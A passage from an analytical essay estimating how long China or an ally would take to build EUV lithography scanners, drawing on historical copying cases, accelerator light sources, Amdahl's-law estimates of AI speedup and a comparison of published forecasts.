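**Speed and reliability.** A government could accept slower scanners than ASML's customers would have. ASML raised its source power from 10 watts to 80 in about three years, and a scanner with an 80-watt source would expose about 64 wafers an hour, roughly half the rate of ASML's first production scanner. A government could stop there and build twice as many scanners, but it would need twice as many sets of mirrors, which are already the hardest part to get. These early sources also ruined their collectors within days,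 so a factory would need a steady supply of replacements. The slow estimate equals ASML's seven years, on the assumption that knowing the answers in advance only makes up for weaker suppliers.

Samsung and TSMC needed two years to reach volume production, and Intel needed more than two and a half years to get from its first High-NA machine to a product. A less experienced chipmaker is unlikely to be faster. Allowing four years leaves time for problems with masks and resist.

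The fast total of nine years is a little less than the 11 years the original effort spent building and testing after 2001. That is optimistic because every stage would have to go well. The stages also depend on each other. If China's mirrors stay rough, every stage will be slow, so a result near either end of the range is more likely than it would be if the stages were independent. And 21 years isn't an upper limit. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's forecast objected that the upper limit might be "never", since there is only one success to learn from.

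Neither total guarantees independence from foreign suppliers. China would have to make its own mirrors by the third stage, because second-hand ones can't equip a fleet. But a factory can import or stockpile resist, so Chinese scanners could be in volume production for years before China could do without Japanese chemicals.

### An ally would have an easier time

An allied country faces fewer of these obstacles. Japanese companies already make mask blanks, mask inspection tools, resists and EUV light sources, and Nikon still makes EUV components. Rapidus has an ASML scanner on which Japanese suppliers could test their products. Japan lacks an up-to-date projection system, a light source as powerful as ASML's and a company willing to combine them.

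Nikon's record suggests that a follower making its own optics would need four to six years to build a full-field prototype. High NA is the best guide to the remaining time, because Intel began with the source, masks and resists largely ready. A new maker that could buy all three might need another three to five years. Even an ally starting from scratch today would therefore need about seven to eleven years in total. Access to suppliers shortens the slow estimate more than the fast one.

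For an ally, the main barriers are contracts, which governments can press companies to change. New contracts would not increase the supply of mirrors, though. ASML has lent Zeiss large sums to expand and still can't meet demand, so for some years each set of mirrors for a second maker would mean one fewer ASML scanner. An ally also has less reason to try, because it can buy from ASML.

### Bombs, bombers and jet engines

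Other copied technologies give a rough check on these figures. The Soviet atomic bomb is the usual example of fast copying. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, about three years after the army took over the project. The Soviet Union had a small programme during the war and made it a top priority in August 1945. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave it detailed information on the American plutonium design, but it still took four years to test its own bomb, in August 1949.

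Plutonium production limited how fast the Soviet crash programme could go. The reactor that made the plutonium started up only in June 1948, nearly three years after the programme began. Soviet scientists knew from the stolen design what to build, but they still had to find uranium, purify graphite and build the plant.

Soviet engineers also copied the American B-29 bomber after three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944. Stalin ordered the copy in June 1945, and it first flew in May 1947. The engineers had complete aircraft to take apart and an industry that already made large aircraft engines. No one has reported a complete ASML EUV scanner in China.

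Chinese jet engines are an example of slow replication. In 1975 China bought a licence for the Spey, a British military engine, with drawings and technical help from Rolls-Royce. Chinese workers had assembled the first ones by 1979, but a version made entirely from Chinese parts wasn't ready until around 2003. The WS-10, a more modern fighter engine that China began developing in the 1980s, came into wide use around 2010, but the air force didn't trust it in its newest aircraft until several years later. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with Franco-American engines.

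As an engineering task, EUV is much closer to the jet engine than to a bomb. A scanner, like an engine, has to run for thousands of hours close to the limits of its materials, while a bomb has to work only once and its cost hardly matters. An engine's turbine blades work in gas hotter than their own melting point and survive because of how the maker casts, cools and coats them. A drawing shows a blade's shape but not how to make a thousand good ones in a row, and the same is true of a scanner's mirrors and droplet nozzles.

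The jet engine comparison probably understates the pace. China could buy Russian engines throughout this period, which made developing its own less urgent, and for years it had no aircraft in service that needed the Spey. It can't buy an EUV scanner from anyone, and the EUV programme looks more like the Soviet bomb in priority and funding. A range of nine to 21 years falls between the four years for the bomb and the roughly 20 to 30 for the engines, which is about right for a difficult engineering task with wartime priority. Three well-known cases can't support a more precise estimate.

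### Would a particle accelerator be quicker?

A follower could also try to avoid the tin source. Two projects, one American and one Chinese, aim to make EUV light with electrons from an accelerator. In both, fast electrons pass through an undulator, a row of magnets with alternating poles that makes them swerve from side to side and give off light. Light waves from randomly spread electrons are out of step and partly cancel, but if the electrons travel in thin slices one wavelength apart, the waves add up and the power grows with the square of the number of electrons.

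In a free-electron laser, the light itself pushes the electrons into slices as they fly along the undulator. The American start-up xLight wants to put one in a separate building and pipe the light to the scanners. In *Reviving Moore's Law with an EUV FEL*, xLight's chief executive, Kelez, outlines three generations of the source, the last with 3,000 watts, and says the wavelength could later go below 13.5 nanometres. According to Bits&Chips' *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source*, one laser would serve 20 scanners or more. Without a spare, an outage would stop all of them, and if the laser were down for 1 percent of the year, the whole factory would lose 88 hours of EUV production.

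xLight has serious backing. In June, NIST (2026), the American standards agency, announced a final award of $150 million for a prototype in Albany. The same month, *xLight EUV bet* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was raising another $350 million under its chairman, the former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger. *Musk Signals Interest in FEL-EUV for Terafab* (TrendForce, 2026) reported that Elon Musk indicated in August that his planned Terafab chip factory might use free-electron lasers.

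xLight's *Building the world's most powerful lasers* promises a prototype that is connected to an ASML scanner and running wafers by 2028. That is a quick schedule for a first machine of its kind, and it relies on ASML for everything except the light. ASML gives the project basic support but expects its own source to be sufficient. Its 1,000-watt demonstration makes that more plausible. Van Gerven thinks that source power will no longer limit throughput, which he expects to reach 400 to 500 wafers an hour eventually.

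The Chinese project, at Tsinghua University, uses a storage ring, in which the same electrons circulate repeatedly. A laser is meant to keep them in slices on every lap, a method called steady-state microbunching. The university set up a task force for it in 2017. Pan (2025), a member of the team, reported that after a single pass of the laser, electrons in a test ring gave off light in step over several laps. That supports the principle, but a useful source has to sustain the slices continuously and at a much shorter wavelength.

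The team was still changing the basic design in 2026. *The lattice design for very high average power steady-state microbunching* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), an abstract for a May conference, describes a ring with 350 watts of EUV light. In July, *Weak-Strong Steady-State Microbunching Accelerator Light Source* (Deng, Chao and colleagues, 2026) proposed a different arrangement for 1,000 watts. They explain that one earlier version made slices 50 to 100 nanometres long, far too long for light of 13.5 nanometres. Another could make them short enough but needed about a gigawatt of laser power, a thousand times more than anyone can store between mirrors today.

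The new arrangement stretches the electron bunches before the laser acts on them and compresses them afterwards, so a megawatt should be enough. A second laser stage has to undo the effect of the first before the next lap. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it can't do so perfectly, and that they still have to synchronise the lasers with the electrons. The ring would also need 52 metres of strong magnets to keep the beam compact, and these would give off 97 kilowatts of radiation, almost a hundred times the EUV output. So far, all of this has only been calculated. The AI Futures Project mentions reports that the ring project has money for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing.

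Suppose the ring worked. A source with 1,000 watts could make up for mediocre coatings. Compared with a 250-watt source and mirrors that reflect 70 percent, it would deliver the same light to the wafer with mirrors that reflect only 62 percent:

1,000 × 0.62¹¹ ≈ 250 × 0.70¹¹

But the first of these mirrors would absorb 380 watts of heat instead of 75, and heat bends mirrors out of shape. A follower with such a ring would still need smooth mirrors, precise stages that work in a vacuum, flawless masks and its own resist. It would also need new optics to carry the light from the ring to each scanner and spread a narrow beam evenly over the mask.

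China is already developing several tin and discharge light sources, and its mirrors appear to be further behind. An accelerator would replace the light source, the part of the scanner on which Chinese engineers have made the most visible progress.

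## How much AI could shorten the work

The estimate of nine to 21 years for a follower assumes that people do the engineering at the usual pace. AI could do part of it much faster, because that part happens on computers. Optical designers and plasma physicists spend much of their time on simulations, programmers write the control software, mask engineers calculate how to distort a pattern so that it prints correctly, and service engineers search machine logs for the causes of faults. The AI Futures Project thinks that coding agents could already help meaningfully with the software, and Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code.

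Other work takes time because something physical has to happen, such as a machine polishing a mirror, a collector wearing out, or a wafer going through hundreds of process steps. AI can plan this work better, but better planning doesn't make a polishing machine remove material faster.

### A formula for the time saved

Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. It works for an engineering project too:

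new time = old time × (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a project would take 12 years without AI, and AI does half of it ten times as fast:

12 × (1 − 0.5 + 0.5/10) = 12 × 0.55 = 6.6 years

AI shortens one half of the work from six years to 0.6, but the other half still takes six years, so the total can't fall below that however large the speedup. A hundredfold speedup instead of a tenfold one would save only about six more months.

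The next table shows how many years the same project takes for different values of p.

| Share that AI speeds up (p) | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

Most of the disagreement about how much AI could shorten EUV development is about p, the share of the development time that AI could speed up. A follower could finish in under two years if p is 0.95, but even unlimited intelligence would save less than two and a half years if p is 0.2.

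p is easy to overestimate because it is a share of calendar time, not labour. Wiley Industry News' *High-NA-EUV for global microchip production* reports that Zeiss put about ten million person-hours into research and development for High NA. That is nearly 6,000 years of full-time work, and AI could perhaps do much of it. But Zeiss had hundreds of people working at the same time, some designing while others built equipment. Faster design work shortens the project only if the people building equipment would otherwise have had to wait for it.

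### How long the physical steps take

Mirrors are among the slowest parts to make. Zeiss' *High-NA-EUV lithography* says the company machines each High-NA mirror for months before it is accurate enough. Slides by Bihr (2022), a Zeiss engineer, show that the company grinds and polishes the mirror, corrects its shape with an ion beam, and then coats it. Zeiss measures the surface and polishes it again several times. The measuring also takes special equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026) describes a vacuum chamber for High-NA mirrors. The chamber is 5 by 10 metres and weighs more than 150 tonnes. A follower would have to build something similar before it could check mirrors of that size.

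Once the parts arrive, ASML has to assemble and test the scanner. This took about 22 weeks until recently, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, and customers wait more than a year between order and delivery.

The most detailed list of times for later steps comes from *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a forum post by an engineer who develops AI tools at a Samsung chip factory in the United States. The post is a weak source because the engineer relied heavily on a language model to write it, took many of the figures second-hand, and in one place gave ASML's annual output as its quarterly output. Still, some of the times agree with better evidence. The post puts assembly at four to five months, or seven to nine including set-up at the chipmaker, which leaves roughly three or four months for set-up. Intel took about that long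 to install its first High-NA scanner.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Machining a High-NA mirror | Months |
| Assembling and testing a scanner at ASML | 22 weeks, to fall to 15 or 16 |
| Setting it up at a chipmaker | 3 to 4 months |
| Taking a wafer through the whole factory | Up to 4 months |
| Raising the yield of a leading-edge process | 1 to 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | 2 to 4 years |
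| Testing a part for 30,000 hours | 3.4 years |
| Opening the first building of Zeiss's latest expansion | 4 years |

If a follower changes its scanner's design so much that it has to build a new machine, its engineers wait about a year to see the full result, even if the mirrors are already in stock and AI does all the thinking instantly. Assembly takes five months, set-up three or four, and making the first finished chips up to four more. Twelve years would leave room for only about 12 such rounds. Most changes are smaller, though, and engineers can try them on an existing scanner within days or weeks.

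These times can also be shortened. ASML expects to get from 22 weeks to 15 or 16 by testing less and by converting clean-room space from research to production. It didn't credit AI with the saving. But ASML has built hundreds of EUV scanners and presumably knows which tests rarely reveal faults. A follower building its fifth scanner would not know which tests it could skip.

### What AI already does at ASML

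ASML has used AI for more than a decade to speed up optical proximity correction, the calculation that adjusts a mask's pattern for distortions in printing. ASML (2026) describes several newer uses, many of them developed with the French company Mistral AI:

- In January 2026 ASML and a customer completed early validation of a generative AI tool for mask correction.
- AI helps choose the settings of the EUV light source, which engineers otherwise find partly by trial and error. In early tests at a customer, this increased the light reaching the wafer.
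- Electron-beam inspection tools can check wafers faster, because AI sharpens the images and picks the places to examine.
- In pilots, AI found the cause of certain faults more than 70 percent faster, and as accurately as engineers did.

Engineers have also used AI to explore more than 12,000 designs, taking cost and ease of manufacture into account.

These are ASML's own figures, from a talk that also promoted its partnership with Mistral, a company in which ASML is a major shareholder. They show real gains on individual tasks, but ASML does not say how much sooner any new machine will be ready. Cutting diagnosis time by 70 percent also reduces downtime by less than 70 percent, because the repair takes just as long. If a fault normally takes four hours to diagnose and six to repair, the scanner would still be down for 7.2 hours instead of ten.

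A follower could not simply copy these tools, because ASML's systems produce terabytes of data and its AI draws on error logs and service records from scanners that have run in factories for years. The Shenzhen team has one prototype, which has probably never run in a way that would produce such records. General-purpose AI would help the team with physics and programming, but not yet with recognising recurring faults.

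ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that AI's effect "on society and industry" would take 10 to 15 years to unfold, according to press reports in September 2026. He was talking about how long the AI boom, and with it the demand for chips, would last. The headline of TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold* (2026) applies the same period to chipmaking, but Fouquet's remark was not an estimate of how long it takes to develop a scanner, with or without AI.

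ASML's plans are more informative. According to another TechSpot headline, ASML is targeting 2033 for High-NA scanners that use larger masks. The company already has High-NA scanners, AI tools and willing customers, but it still expects to need about seven years, partly because mask makers also have to adapt.

### The case for an industrial explosion

Some researchers expect AI to speed up physical work as much as office work. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes a future in which robots build factories that make more and better robots, and tentatively estimates that the number of robots could double in about a year at first, and eventually in days or weeks. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, also discusses the case for weekly doubling. According to Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent AI could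 create a robot economy in months. The lithography forecast from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, is much slower because it starts from ASML's history and treats AI's effect as a large uncertainty.

Binder estimates a doubling time of about a year using a more conservative method. He uses the US government's tables of what 402 industries bought from each other in 2017 to calculate how fast production could grow if machines did all the work, assuming no new technology. But the first doubling of the whole economy would take several years, because there are few robots to start with.

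Binder also responds to the objection that some tasks will resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. By the same arithmetic, the formula gives a maximum gain of 20-fold when p is 0.95. But Binder's result depends on moving people from the 19 automated tasks to the remaining one, which can increase a factory's output but can't shorten a 30,000-hour test.

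His calculation also covers only goods that industry already knows how to make. A follower could use it to help estimate how fast one good scanner might become a fleet, but not how long that first scanner would take to develop. Davidson and Hadshar accept that some technologies may have to wait until the industrial explosion is under way, because researchers need physical infrastructure for their experiments. EUV seems a likely example, since engineers need working optics and a factory before they can study most of the later problems.

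A commenter on Tom Davidson's 2025 post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* applies the argument directly to ASML. The commenter argues that if only one AI company had superintelligence, it could offer ASML's suppliers enormous sums and build its own machines in less than six months. Another commenter replies that this would take many months longer, because ASML equipped its factories with many years' worth of its suppliers' output.

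The reply looks right if the methods are anything like today's. ASML's own assembly and testing took 22 weeks, which would leave only 4 weeks of a half-year deadline for everything else. Its new target would still leave only 10 or 11 weeks, and the mirrors take months to make. The AI company could meet the deadline if it took over mirrors Zeiss had already made for ASML. China can't do that, because Zeiss would not be allowed to sell it the mirrors.

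A superintelligent AI might speed up or avoid the slow steps by inventing, for example, a faster way to polish mirrors or a method of printing chips that needs no EUV mirrors. ASML's history would then no longer be a useful guide to how long the work would take.

### Fewer experiments, and more of them at once

The strict minimum of six years in the first example assumes that AI leaves the physical work unchanged. It might reduce the number of experiments. If the physical part takes 1/r of its former time, the formula becomes

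new time = old time × ((1 − p)/r + p/s)

With p at 0.5 and s at 10, the 12 years fall to 6.6. Cutting the physical work by a fifth lowers that to 5.4 years, and halving it lowers it to 3.6. Even the smaller cut saves more time than making the AI a hundred times as fast. A follower would therefore gain more from AI that chooses experiments well than from AI that only calculates faster.

The original effort partly supports this. Modelling helped ASML's engineers work out how to spread the tin before the main laser pulse, and with better models they might have done so sooner. But the builders of the American test stand learned only by running it that ethanol left carbon on the mirrors, an effect that a simulation can miss if nobody has thought to include it.

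Chip factories have the same problem on a larger scale. The Samsung engineer explains that a change at step 50 of a process can cause a defect at step 350, and that some defects appear only when a factory runs a thousand wafers a day. AI can find the cause faster, but only after the factory has run the wafers and produced the data. If AI did all office work at ten times human speed, the engineer expects that advanced chip capacity would grow by only 16.8 to 18.2 percent a year, up from 14 percent. The post calls this estimate a guess.

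Automated laboratories could shorten the work by running more experiments. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported on the A-Lab, in which robots mix, heat and analyse powders and AI decides what to try next. In 17 days it made about two thirds of nearly 60 target compounds, although other chemists disputed whether the compounds were new. No one seems to have published a comparable result for EUV mirrors or resists, or measured how much time an automated laboratory saves in developing them.

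Such a laboratory would probably help a follower most with resist, because chemists can test many small samples and each test is short. But it would need a source of EUV light to expose the samples, and China's resist makers have little access to suitable equipment. The laboratory would help much less with mirrors. Each mirror is large and expensive and takes months to make, so a team can't make a thousand of them to find the best polishing recipe. It could try recipes on small test pieces first, but those don't show whether a recipe is as accurate over a large curved surface.

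Running experiments in parallel also has a limit that money can't remove. A participant in the discussion of Davidson's post points out that experiments run in sequence may be worth more than the same number run at once, because each can build on the last. A state with 20 test scanners could try 20 settings in a month, but it would have to choose all 20 before seeing any results.

AI could also help people with little experience do skilled work. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that workers could wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold: roughly double from better individual work, triple from better-run organisations, and double again because people who lose office jobs would move to manual ones.

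The Shenzhen project already films its graduates working on components, and AI could use the recordings to train the next group. This could partly make up for a follower's lack of experienced staff. But the estimated gains come largely from bringing average workers and companies up to the level of the best, and China's best EUV mirror makers still appear to be well behind Zeiss.

### A reasonable value for p

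Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but hardly at all about how long particular technologies would take to develop with it. It recommends choosing one technology, stating what the AI can do and how many copies are available, and then estimating the time. Epoch AI knows of only one public example of such an estimate, Binder's work on energy production.

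For EUV, p probably varies widely between parts of the project. It should be fairly high for the light source, where engineers need plasma models, control software and quick tests on existing hardware, and low for mirrors and lifetime tests. In the final stage before products go on sale, AI would save time mainly by reducing the number of months-long rounds through the factory.

With AI of the kind available in 2026, a reasonable guess for p, the share of the whole project that AI could speed up, is 0.3 to 0.6. If AI did that share ten times as fast, a 12-year project would take between 5.5 and 8.8 years. A tenfold speed-up is generous for work that people still have to check and approve. Fewer physical experiments would shorten the project further, while suppliers that can't keep up would lengthen it. Much more capable AI with good robots could raise p well above 0.6.

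One sign of that would be a sudden rise in ASML's own output, since ASML has better data and suppliers than any follower. The Samsung engineer says it would be a reason to reconsider if AI helped ASML go from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. The largest increase ASML has discussed so far would bring its output to about 110 machines in 2028.

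## Dated forecasts and the bounds they support

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project and The Substrate published what is probably the most detailed public forecast of when China will have its own EUV scanners. They chose a demanding milestone, which is large-scale commercial use of Chinese machines to make chips of the "5-nanometre" generation or better. Only ASML has reached it, so they use that company's history as a yardstick in two ways.

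The industry method compares whole efforts. The EUV LLC formed in 1997, and TSMC began using EUV for 5-nanometre chips in 2020, 23 years later. China's effort could have started in 2015, when the "Made in China 2025" plan made EUV a national goal, or around 2021, after Huawei had lost access to TSMC and turned to Chinese toolmakers:

2015 + 23 = 2038

2021 + 23 = 2044

The product method starts from the machine China already has. The forecasters match the Shenzhen prototype of 2025 with ASML's alpha demo tools, as they were in either 2008 or 2006:

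2025 + (2020 − 2008) = 2037

2025 + (2020 − 2006) = 2039

The forecasters use the midpoint of each range as the median, which gives 2041 and 2038, and conclude that any forecast should start from the late 2030s. These are base-rate forecasts that still need to be adjusted for the differences between China and ASML. They discuss many of these differences but don't give an adjusted date.

### How well the arithmetic holds up

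The range of 2037 to 2039 is narrow because it reflects only the uncertainty about which of ASML's years the prototype corresponds to. A bigger uncertainty is whether China would then need as long as ASML did, which nobody can measure from a single precedent. If China took a third less or a third more than ASML's 14 years, the range would run from about 2034 to 2044. ASML was also the only one of the three companies that tried to develop EUV to succeed, since Canon and Nikon gave up.

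Both starting dates are open to dispute. VerWey dates the start of applied research on EUV to 1993, four years before the consortium. Counting from 1993 would move the industry forecast to between 2042 and 2048. The Chinese starting date is that of a national plan, which is a weak equivalent of a funded consortium with its own researchers.

China's progress so far fits a start in 2021 better than one in 2015. In 2025, four years after 2021 and ten after 2015, the Shenzhen machine was producing light. That is a little short of what the American test stand had achieved four years after 1997, when it had just printed its first scanned images. It is further short of what ASML's alpha demo tools could do ten years after 1997, when they were working in two research centres and could print full fields. Unless China speeds up, the industry method therefore supports 2044 more than 2038.

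The product method probably ranks the prototype too high. The alpha demo tools printed full fields from the start, while no one has reported an image from the Shenzhen machine. The prototype is closer to where the original effort stood in 2001, which adds five years to the forecast. On the other hand, the method doesn't account for China's knowledge of what worked. About seven of the years between 2001 and 2019 were lost to shortages of money, dead ends and slow suppliers, and a follower might avoid some or all of those delays. The next table shows the forecast with these corrections.

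| Assumption about the 2025 prototype | Years still needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to ASML's tool in 2008 | 12 | 2037 |
| Equal to ASML's tool in 2006 | 14 | 2039 |
| Five years short of the 2006 tool | 19 | 2044 |
| Five years short, but China avoids the dead ends and money shortages (5 years) | 14 | 2039 |
| Five years short, but China also avoids the supplier delays (7 years in all) | 12 | 2037 |

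The two corrections roughly cancel out, so the product method's dates are reasonable even though its two assumptions are not. The dates may be a year or two early, because the prototype had apparently still not printed anything by the end of 2026. It would be hard to defend assuming that known solutions save much more time, because ASML already knew all of them when it began High NA with Zeiss and still needed nearly ten years to reach production.

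### The same method on immersion DUV

The AI Futures Project also applied its methods to immersion DUV, where there is more Chinese progress to compare them with. The milestone is large-scale commercial production of 7-nanometre chips with Chinese immersion scanners. The industry method adds the 30 years between Nikon's first DUV research tool in 1988 and TSMC's 7-nanometre production in 2018 to the founding of SMEE in 2002, which gives 2032. The later bound adds the 27 years between ASML's first 248-nanometre scanner in 1991 and TSMC's production in 2018 to the date of SMEE's first such machine, 2011, which gives 2038.

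The product method compares the Shanghai scanner that SMIC was testing in 2025 with ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took eight more years to build a scanner capable of 7 nanometres, and TSMC was in production three years after that. Adding the same intervals to 2025 gives a forecast of 2033 for the scanner and 2036 for production.

None of these dates has arrived yet, but the industry method can be checked against an earlier milestone, the first immersion scanner. The forecasters date ASML's to 2004, 16 years after 1988 and 13 after 1991. Adding those intervals to SMEE's dates gives 2018 and 2024. SMIC was reportedly testing a Chinese immersion scanner in 2025, one to seven years later than the method would have predicted. China took longer than the companies that first developed immersion, even though it knew from the start that the technology worked.

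That doesn't prove a follower is always slower, because China had little reason to hurry while its factories could buy from ASML. As late as 2023, a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine in their fabs". The result also depends on which company's founding starts the count. Yuliangsheng, which made the scanner, was about three years old when SMIC's tests became public, although it had foreign parts and engineers who had reportedly come from Huawei. Counting from SMEE's founding instead gives 23 years.

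China may not be as far ahead of this forecast as The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* suggested in July 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the first scanners are for checking production lines, and the AI Futures Project had already expected a Chinese scanner in 2027 comparable to the one ASML launched in 2009.

In September 2026, UBS forecast that China would be producing immersion scanners in high volume in two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031. Those scanners could at first print only 28-nanometre chips. ASML took six years to get from its 2009 model to the one capable of 7 nanometres. If China took as long after reaching high volume, it would have a 7-nanometre scanner between 2034 and 2037, within the AI Futures Project's range. China could be faster, because SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips on ASML's scanners and wouldn't have to develop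 the process from scratch.

China's plans point to a slightly earlier date. In March 2026 a group of Chinese academics and executives proposed a trial production line for 7-nanometre chips, using only Chinese equipment, as an aim of the five-year plan that runs to 2030. Commercial production would follow some time later, perhaps in the early 2030s. If Chinese scanners were printing 7-nanometre chips in volume well before 2032, it would be clear that the forecasters' method gives dates that are too late, and their EUV dates would deserve less trust too.

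### Forecasts of ten years or more

UBS considers it unlikely that China will develop a real alternative to ASML's best EUV scanners within ten years, or before about 2036. Its analysts looked at Chinese patents, especially for light sources and lasers, and judged the technology to be about as mature as ASML's was in 2004. ASML reached volume production 15 years later, so the same pace from 2026 would put Chinese volume production in 2041. TNW's headline, *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, greatly understates the forecast, since "this decade" ends in 2030. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reports in *半導體丨瑞銀:中國光刻技術十年內難媲美艾司摩爾頂尖設備* that UBS also expects Chinese scanners to stay in China, because of regulation and because their yield and throughput would probably be worse than ASML's.

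China's patents probably make its whole EUV scanner look more mature than it is, because many of them cover light sources, the country's strongest area. However, secret work in Shenzhen may not show up in patents. UBS doesn't make lithography equipment, but it writes for investors, who care mainly about whether ASML will lose sales.

Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University expressed a similar view in April 2026. He told The Star that China could manage a one-off demonstration but was unlikely to develop a system for high-volume manufacturing within the next decade. He cited China's lack of experience, for example in handling hydrogen and particles.

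In September 2026 Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's semiconductor business, called 15 years a "reasonable estimate" of how long China would need to develop its own EUV scanner, but added that Chinese progress was hard to judge. *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과"* (권, 2026) reports that he was responding to a figure someone else had suggested. News of the UBS report had appeared the day before, so the 15 years may come from that report and shouldn't count as a separate estimate. *Machine EUV* (Rahmoune, 2026) presents the same remark as a 15-year gap between China and the West, which is a different claim.

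ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in a November 2026 podcast that the lack of EUV scanners left China's advanced chipmaking about 10 to 15 years behind, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！* (2026). The size of that gap does not establish when China will catch up. SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips, which TSMC introduced in 2018, so by that measure the gap is eight years. But if China first used its own EUV scanners in volume in 2038, it would be 19 years behind Samsung and TSMC on that milestone.

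Fouquet had used the same figure in 2024, as Shilov reported in *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. Either China had come no closer in two years, or Fouquet repeats a round number. Shilov thought then that China could copy one of ASML's older immersion scanners much sooner than a recent one, and the Shanghai machine suggests that was right.

ASML and Zeiss have a commercial interest in these statements. They earn money from DUV scanners sold to China and oppose tighter export controls, and a large Chinese lag supports the argument that the present controls are enough. Rohmund said that further controls would only speed up Chinese innovation. But the two companies also know better than anyone else how hard the mirrors and the scanner are to make.

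### Forecasts of 2030 or soon after

Dylan Patel, who heads the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, predicted in March 2026 that China would have entirely Chinese DUV tools and "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. The AI Futures Project, which cites the forecast, doesn't report his reasoning. SemiAnalysis has no obvious stake in an early or a late date. A pre-commercial tool can be many years from production, so Patel's forecast is compatible with volume production in the late 2030s.

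Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the AI chip company Nvidia, also expects China to have its own advanced lithography tools by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*. "Advanced" could mean EUV or only immersion DUV. Nvidia would like to sell more chips in China, and export controls seem less worthwhile if China will soon have its own tools.

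The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) has the clearest milestone. Before January 2030, there must be a Chinese EUV scanner that exposes at least 90 wafers an hour, and machines for research or demonstration don't count. In late 2024, the question's volunteer forecasters gave this a 45 percent chance.

That looks far too high. A scanner like ASML's would need a source of roughly 125 to 150 watts to expose 90 wafers an hour. ASML first shipped a 125-watt source in 2015, nine years after its alpha demo tools. China has no reported equivalent of the alpha tools yet and has only three years left. The forecasters didn't know about the Shenzhen prototype, but they had little to lose by being wrong, because RAND had decided not to score the question.

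The volunteers also answered RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), which required an immersion scanner, produced before January 2026, that could process at least 140 wafers an hour. They put the probability at 37 percent, and no Chinese machine is known to have met the requirement. When the initiative launched the questions, it said RAND planned to compare the volunteers' forecasts with those of its own analysts.

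RAND published the comparison in May 2026 as *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*. Its other method was a Delphi workshop, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing each other's. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), the experts were slightly more accurate than the crowd and put more weight on how little time China had. Only the 2026 deadline had passed by then, so the result is very weak evidence about which method is better.

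Forecasters on the website Metaculus were even more optimistic in 2025, again before news of the prototype. On *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023), 38 people gave a combined estimate of 80 percent. On a related question, 35 people gave 90 percent to a Chinese factory using EUV in volume production before 2033. The second estimate can be higher, even though volume production is the harder achievement, because it doesn't necessarily require a Chinese firm to market a machine. A factory could in principle use imported scanners, or Chinese ones that nobody offers for sale.

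A third question, Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023), had a median forecast of November 2027, with a quarter of the probability on dates before mid-September 2025. The median moved five months earlier when the number of forecasters rose from 27 to 28. These forecasting groups are small, and none gives its reasoning.

The table below puts the milestones side by side.

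| Forecast | What China has to achieve | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | EUV scanners in large-scale commercial use at "5 nanometres" | 2037 to 2044 |
| UBS, 2026 | A real alternative to ASML's best EUV scanners | Unlikely before 2036 |
| Ahn, 2026 | An EUV system for high-volume manufacturing | Unlikely before 2036 |
| Rohmund, 2026 | Its own EUV scanner | About 2041 |
| Fouquet, 2026 | None: describes the present gap | 10 to 15 years behind |
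| Patel, 2026 | "Pre-commercial" EUV tools | 2030 |
| Jensen Huang, 2026 | "Advanced" lithography tools | 2030 |
| RAND crowd, 2024 | An EUV scanner with 90 wafers an hour, not a prototype | 45% before 2030 |
| Metaculus, 2025 | An EUV scanner on the market | 80% before 2033 |
| Metaculus, 2025 | A "fully functional" EUV scanner | Median 2027 |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the forecasts use different milestones. Patel's date is for when a machine exists, while UBS, Ahn and the AI Futures Project forecast when factories can rely on one. Those three do disagree with the two crowds, which gave China a good chance of having a production scanner by the early 2030s. The crowds' estimates are older and come without reasons, so they deserve less weight.

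### From one good machine to a fleet

A country with one factory making EUV chips still lacks the fleet of scanners needed to equip an industry. A fleet here means 100 scanners fit for production, about a year and a half of ASML's output at the 2026 rate. ASML began shipping them in 2017 and passed 100 in 2021, two years after the first products with EUV-made chips went on sale.

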